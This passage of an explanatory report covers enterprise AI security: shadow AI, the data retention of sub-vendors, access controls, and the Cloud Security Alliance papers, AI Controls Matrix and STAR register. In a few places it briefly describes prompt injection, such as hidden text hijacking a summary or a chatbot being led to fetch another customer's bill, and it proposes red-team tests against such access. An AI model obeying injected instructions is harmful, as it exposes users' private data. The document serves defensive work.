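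The comparison is weaker for finding and fixing the problem. A free chatbot account is harder to find because it produces no invoice, while a department's cloud purchase usually does. The security team can correct a cloud service's settings once it finds the service, but changing a chatbot's settings won't bring back a customer list that an employee has already pasted into it.

Shadow AI is common. *Everyone’s using AI at work. Here’s how companies can keep data safe* (Goldman, 2025) reports a study by the data security company Varonis, which found staff using unapproved applications at nearly every company. At nearly half of the companies, employees used AI applications that Varonis considered high-risk. A single employee is enough to put a company in either group, so these figures measure how widespread the problem is, not how much data leaks. A finding by the software company Ivanti is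 more telling: nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it completely from management. Varonis and Ivanti both sell products in this area.

Ivanti's figure is also the best argument against a general ban. Brooke Johnson, who runs security and human resources there, argues that bans teach employees to hide their use better, which makes it harder for the company to monitor. Samsung chose a ban in 2023, while Amazon allowed careful use. Banning a particular tool with bad terms still makes sense, as long as staff have an approved one that does the same job. Code42 suggested blocking pastes into unapproved tools and training people when they make a mistake, which is easier to defend than an unenforceable rule.

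Written policies, which the ChatGPT paper put first among its recommendations for business, can also make employees too cautious. The password company 1Password told Goldman that the wording of its AI policy had this effect on many employees.

### The "vendor of my vendor"

A company that approves a tool may still not know where its data goes. Heide called this the "vendor of my vendor" problem, in which a company signs a contract with a software supplier that relies on another firm the company never asked about. He told Streetman that he had seen several data breaches happen this way, though he didn't name any.

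Chatbots fit this description well. In a hypothetical example, an insurer buys a customer service chatbot from a small supplier. The supplier promises to delete conversations after seven days, and the insurer repeats the promise to its customers. But the supplier has no model of its own, so it sends each conversation to a large AI company, which keeps it for 30 days. The insurer has therefore told its customers something false, even though the supplier deletes its own copies on time.

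Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to its strongest models on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the supplier moves from an older Claude model under a zero-retention agreement to Fable 5.2 after the insurer signs, the storage terms may change even though the insurer's contract stays the same. Anthropic found that large companies take this seriously, because adding another firm that holds their data means notifying customers and updating contracts.

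Heide's first remedy is a security review before anyone signs a contract. He recommended using CSA's Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), a standard list of questions about a cloud provider's security controls. The customer sends it to the vendor, which answers questions on topics such as identity, storage and backups. The customer can then see whether the vendor uses other third parties, and can object while it still has bargaining power.

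In the insurer's case, that question would have revealed the AI company. But the vendor supplies the answers, and they describe its practices only at the time it responds. Heide presented the CAIQ as a cloud questionnaire, and CSA has since written controls specifically for AI. A buyer in 2023 would have had to add questions about which model the supplier uses, who trains on the conversations, how long each firm keeps them, and whether the supplier will give notice before changing models.

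His other remedy is the shared responsibility model, a written division of security duties between a provider and its customer. Heide thought many customers wrongly assume that a cloud vendor will do everything for them. OpenAI sets out a similar division for its business products. It promises to encrypt data, including data it exchanges with its service providers, and the customer decides who has access and which internal sources to connect. If an employer connects its entire document store to ChatGPT and gives everyone an account, junior staff may be able to read salary files even if OpenAI meets all of its commitments.

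### Who gets access, and for how long

Heide didn't think companies needed very advanced technology to control access. He told Streetman that baseline measures protect "almost just as well", and that companies can reach them quite easily once they commit time and money. He recommended four:

- **Single sign-on:** employees use one company login for many applications, so the company can cut off a leaver in one place.
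- **Multi-factor authentication:** a login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as the password.
- **Role-based access:** an employee's job determines what they can open.
- **Just-in-time privilege:** someone receives powerful rights for a particular task and loses them afterwards.

He was describing cloud applications, but each measure is also useful for chatbots. Multi-factor authentication protects the stored conversations, which may contain months of company business. Role-based access would keep the salary files from junior staff, if the chatbot applies the same limits as the document store. Temporary rights are especially useful for an AI assistant that can take actions, because an injected instruction can do less damage if the assistant's access has expired.

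Single sign-on covers only the applications that the company has connected to it, so an employee with a personal chatbot account never goes through it. None of the four measures stops an authorised person from pasting the wrong document into an authorised tool.

Heide advised companies moving to the cloud to decide who will provide access and "who's going to turn it off". The second decision is easy to neglect with AI tools, because teams often adopt them as a trial that nobody formally ends.

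### Blaming the user

Streetman asked Heide whether attackers target users because they are the "weakest link". Heide agreed, and called the end user "your number one barrier for security". This arguably shifts the blame from the people who design systems to those who have to use them. Bargury's victim was using the product as intended when they asked for a summary, and training can't teach people to spot text they can't see.

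Some security chiefs still talk this way about AI. James Robinson of the security company Netskope told Goldman that "what we have is not a technology problem, but a user challenge". He was more sympathetic to users when he added that security teams should find out how people use the tools and adjust the policies if necessary.

The same is true of Heide. His remedies require fairly little of ordinary users, since administrators set up the logins and roles and buyers question the vendors. He blamed the extent of the damage from stolen credentials on companies that hadn't put enough controls in place. The objection applies more strongly to the ChatGPT paper, which repeatedly asks users to watch for attacks that they often have no way to notice.

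Heide also welcomed cloud vendors' decision to require some security on customers' storage, which many customers had left open to the internet. Chatbot providers could similarly leave training off in personal accounts until the user turns it on.

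## The CSA papers on who is responsible for AI security

Between May 2024 and January 2025, a CSA working group published three papers on who in a company should be responsible for AI security. Heide helped run the group, but the papers are collective work and nothing in them counts as his personal opinion. They are most useful as a list of duties with suggested job titles for each. Many of their targets are too vague to measure. CSA has since added a detailed set of controls and a public register. It is easier to use these to show that a company has a control than to show that the control stops attacks.

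### Heide's part in the work

The working group wanted to find out how AI changes what security teams do and need to know, including the teams that detect intruders and those that secure a company's own products. The Cloud Security Alliance page for the group listed Heide and research analyst Alex Kaluza as its leaders. The group also had four co-chairs from outside CSA's staff, including Nick Hamilton, then head of governance, risk and compliance at OpenAI. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) quoted all four when it presented a draft of the first paper that April.

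The credits suggest that Heide was more an organiser than an author. In the paper on core security, the CSA names Jerry Huang and Ken Huang as lead authors, thanks more than 40 reviewers, and lists Heide and four colleagues as CSA staff. For the governance paper, it lists ten people, including Heide, without explaining what each did. In its press release for the paper on tools, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) names Ken Huang and Michael Roza as lead authors and doesn't mention Heide.

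He may still have suggested ideas or edited drafts. But CSA credited him as an author of the ChatGPT paper, so it probably chose the different credit deliberately.

### What the three papers cover

The core security paper came out on 5 May 2024 and covers data, models and vulnerabilities. The data duties it lists include checking that training data is genuine, removing people's names from it and collecting no more than necessary. For models, the paper covers who may use or change them, and how to release a new version to a few users first and return to the old one if something goes wrong. The part on vulnerabilities addresses the slow patching that badly hurts defenders. It covers listing AI systems, scanning them for flaws, deciding which flaws to fix first and tracking the repairs.

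Much of this is for companies that train or run their own models, so a company that buys a finished chatbot can skip a good deal of it.

The governance paper followed on 21 October 2024 and covers risk management, compliance, safety culture and shadow AI. The group suggests rehearsing four kinds of attack on AI systems, such as planting false examples in training data, but prompt injection isn't one of them. The paper on tools and applications does cover defences against prompt injection, along with secure coding and the checking of outputs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance summary. It also covers suppliers and how employees use generative AI, so it is probably the best starting point for a company that uses AI but doesn't build it.

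The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) changed its plans for the series. In May 2024 it presented the core security paper as part of a different set of three, alongside papers on AI resilience and regulation.

### How the group analyses a duty

The group examines each duty under six headings:

1. evaluation criteria, which should give the company something to measure;
2. a RACI chart, which names who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed;
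3. a strategy for putting the duty into practice;
4. continuous monitoring and reporting;
5. access control, meaning who may open or change the systems and data involved;
6. the standards and laws that apply.

In a RACI chart, the responsible people do the work, the accountable person answers for the result, the consulted people give advice before a decision, and the informed people hear about it. The group says its job titles are for reference only. It wants companies to settle the duties first and decide which of their staff should take them on. This is sensible because many companies have no chief AI officer or data governance board.

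The group applies the method unevenly. In the core security paper, the duty to check that data is genuine has no entry for access control and no separate list of standards. In the governance paper, the entry on threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system, contains an instruction for companies to designate the people in the RACI chart but no suggestion of who they should be.

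The targets vary even more. The group asks companies to encrypt all stored and transmitted data with 256-bit AES or stronger, which an auditor can check. It also asks them to aim for "at least a good percentage decrease" in unnecessary data, which is too vague for any company to know for certain whether it has met the target.

### Example: a chatbot that reads customer records

Suppose a broadband company with 400,000 customers adds a chatbot to its website. Customers sign in and ask about their bills, and the chatbot looks up the answers in their records. The main danger is that it will show one customer another customer's address or payments.

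The relevant duty in the core security paper is "Access Control to Data". The group's most important requirement under this duty is that an AI model should follow the access rules of the systems that supply its data. The table shows the group's general advice beside one way the broadband company could apply it.

| Part of the method | The group's advice | The broadband company's version |
|---|---|---|
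| Target | Less than 0.5% unauthorised access incidents a year | No lookup opens another customer's record |
| Responsible | Security teams | The security team sets and tests the limits |
| Accountable | Chief information security officer | The same officer, who can stop the launch |
| Consulted | Data governance bodies, data custodians, IT teams | The customer database manager, IT and the head of customer service |
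| Informed | Operational teams | Call centre staff |
| Implementation | Multi-factor authentication, role-based access, least privilege | The chatbot can read the signed-in customer's billing details but can't change them |
| Monitoring | Check access logs and carry out audits | A program compares the signed-in account with every record opened |
| Access control | Review permissions regularly | The security team reviews the chatbot's rights every three months |
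| Standards | ISO 42001, ISO 27001, NIST 800-53 and others | The same |

The company needs its own target because the group doesn't explain what the 0.5% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of lookups, and the chatbot makes 2 million a year, the company could show customers the wrong record 9,999 times a year and still meet the group's target. A target of zero is stricter and easier to understand.

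Least privilege means giving a person or program only the rights it needs. The safest way to do this here is for the chatbot to pass the customer's own login to the database, which then blocks access to any other record. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make the model request a neighbour's bill, the database still rejects the request. A chatbot with one account that can open all 400,000 records would have to rely on the model refusing every such request.

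Before launch, the security team could create two test customers and try several hundred ways of getting the second customer's record while signed in as the first. A single success would mean the limits don't work. After launch, the daily comparison of accounts and records would show whether the limits still work.

This measure misses hijacked accounts, because when a thief signs in with a customer's stolen password, the account and the record still match and the log looks normal. The company would need multi-factor authentication to make hijacking harder, and a separate count of hijacked accounts to know how often it happens.

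The example also differs from the group's chart in listing the head of customer service as someone to consult. That person decides what the chatbot is for and, if not consulted, might ask for a new feature, such as changing a customer's address, after the security team has finished its tests.

### Unapproved tools

In the governance paper, the Cloud Security Alliance group advises companies to deal with shadow AI by making an inventory of their AI systems, comparing it with what people actually use and investigating the differences. It suggests methods such as scanning the network and using software that stops employees from sending sensitive data to unapproved services.

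The group also wants companies to offer a central platform of approved tools and a quick way to request others, so that employees have less reason to go around the rules. It warns that intrusive monitoring can damage trust and morale.

The assignment of roles is less convincing. The chief data officer and the chief information security officer are both accountable for the inventory. The chief AI officer is accountable for comparing it with actual use, and the security officer for finding unauthorised systems. If an unapproved chatbot went unnoticed for a year, each of the three could reasonably blame another. A RACI chart is supposed to prevent this, so a company should make one of them accountable for all shadow AI.

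One of the group's measures is the percentage of unauthorised AI use that the company detects and deals with. To calculate it, the company would need to know how much use it hasn't detected. An anonymous survey could give a rough estimate, although some employees wouldn't trust it.

### Acceptable use and suppliers

The group thinks every organisation should have an AI usage policy, as a separate document or as part of its existing rules on acceptable use. The policy should explain which uses are allowed, whom to ask for advice and how to report an incident. It should use language that all employees understand, ideally with simple examples. An employee would find "don't paste customer names into a personal chatbot account" easier to follow than a rule against "inappropriate data sharing".

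The group makes the chief technology officer accountable for this policy. Its measures for the policy include how many employees complete the training and how well they understand the policy, which surveys or assessments can test. Understanding is the more useful measure, since people can complete a course without learning much. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* also recommends deciding who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity involving generative AI.

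The core security paper extends the shared responsibility model to AI by dividing a service into three layers. The platform provider looks after the model, the application's owner looks after its connections to data, and the organisation using it looks after accounts, training and acceptable use. If the broadband company builds its own chatbot on another firm's model, it is responsible for the last two layers, so it is at fault, not the model's provider, if it connects the chatbot to the wrong records.

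The governance paper also advises companies to prepare for supplier failures by rehearsing an outage, considering more than one provider, and writing guarantees of availability and help with recovery into contracts. The group expects contract lawyers to negotiate terms specific to AI. Suppliers are one of the three main subjects of the tools paper.

### How this compares with Heide's advice

The papers' advice matches most of what Heide told Streetman about cloud services. Like him, the CSA recommends multi-factor authentication, role-based access and close attention to suppliers. The duty it describes to retire old models resembles his advice to decide who will turn access off, and least privilege is close to the just-in-time rights he described.

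This agreement doesn't show that Heide shaped the papers. Security professionals widely recommend these measures, and the group cites outside standards for them.

The group goes well beyond Heide's interviews by setting targets and making particular executives accountable. It also covers training data, changes to models and prompt injection, none of which he discussed in detail. But his shorter list is more practical for a small company. A firm with one IT manager could introduce his four access measures fairly soon, while following the papers might require that manager to fill a dozen executive roles and carry out hundreds of tasks.

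### The AI Controls Matrix, its questionnaire and STAR for AI

CSA has since turned this kind of advice into controls that companies can assess. Its *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) sets out 243 control objectives in 18 areas, such as identity, data security and model security. A control objective is a result that a company's security measures should achieve. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 247, and describes the accompanying assessment and audit material as just as important as the extra controls.

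Two of the controls listed by the Cloud Security Alliance address problems discussed in earlier sections. One is on prompt injection. The other is on a "service Bill of Materials", essentially a list of what a service is made from, which could help with Heide's "vendor of my vendor" problem.

The matrix comes with an AI version of the CAIQ, called the AI-CAIQ, which CSA opened to public comment in spring 2025. Buyers no longer have to write all their own questions about a supplier's AI, but they still rely on the supplier to answer accurately.

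STAR is CSA's public register of security assessments. In the original cloud programme, a company can publish a self-assessment or have an outside auditor assess it. STAR for AI extends the programme to AI services. A self-assessment is much weaker evidence than an outside audit, so readers of the register need to know which kind a company has had.

CSA is also preparing an annex to the matrix, connected with a planned report on controls for catastrophic AI risks. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) lists pilot assessments for the first half of 2027 and entries in the public register for the second half. Until then, buyers can't learn from a STAR for AI entry whether a company meets the annex.

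### Whether the controls work

Critics object that such frameworks record whether a company has controls but don't show that the controls work. The governance paper partly supports this objection. One of its measures is the number of controls for each category of risk, so the broadband company could improve its score by adding three weak controls to one good one. The group also suggests measuring how often a company tests whether its controls are effective, but frequent tests aren't necessarily good ones.

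CSA addresses this problem with outside audits. The governance paper made hiring external auditors optional. The newer matrix includes audit materials, and companies can publish the results through STAR. An auditor could catch a company that wrote a good policy and then ignored it. At the broadband company, for example, the auditor could inspect the database rules, choose 30 days at random and check that someone investigated every mismatch in the log.

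The auditor might still miss a new form of prompt injection, because checking records of a control is different from attacking the system it protects. Auditing also has a commercial problem, because companies usually pay their own auditors and audit firms benefit when more companies adopt a standard. One such firm, Schellman, publishes advice on using the matrix alongside ISO 42001.

CSA's case for the matrix is mostly about how it was made and how much it covers. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* calls it expert-driven and consensus-based. In July 2026 CSA compared it with AIUC-1, another AI security standard, and found that AIUC-1 had no equivalent for 104 of the matrix's controls, or 42%. Only seven of those are specific to AI. The other 97 concern ordinary matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards.

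None of this measures whether companies that use the matrix suffer fewer or smaller breaches. A good study would compare them with similar companies that don't use it, and would account for careful companies being more likely to adopt a framework. The best indirect support is Palo Alto Networks' finding that preventable gaps contributed to most of the incidents it handled. If that finding is right, a thorough search for gaps should help, whichever list a company uses.

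A company buying a chatbot should therefore ask for both the completed AI-CAIQ and the results of recent attempts to break into the product. The broadband company's test with two customer accounts would take a few days, and a buyer would learn more about that danger from it than from another page of answers.
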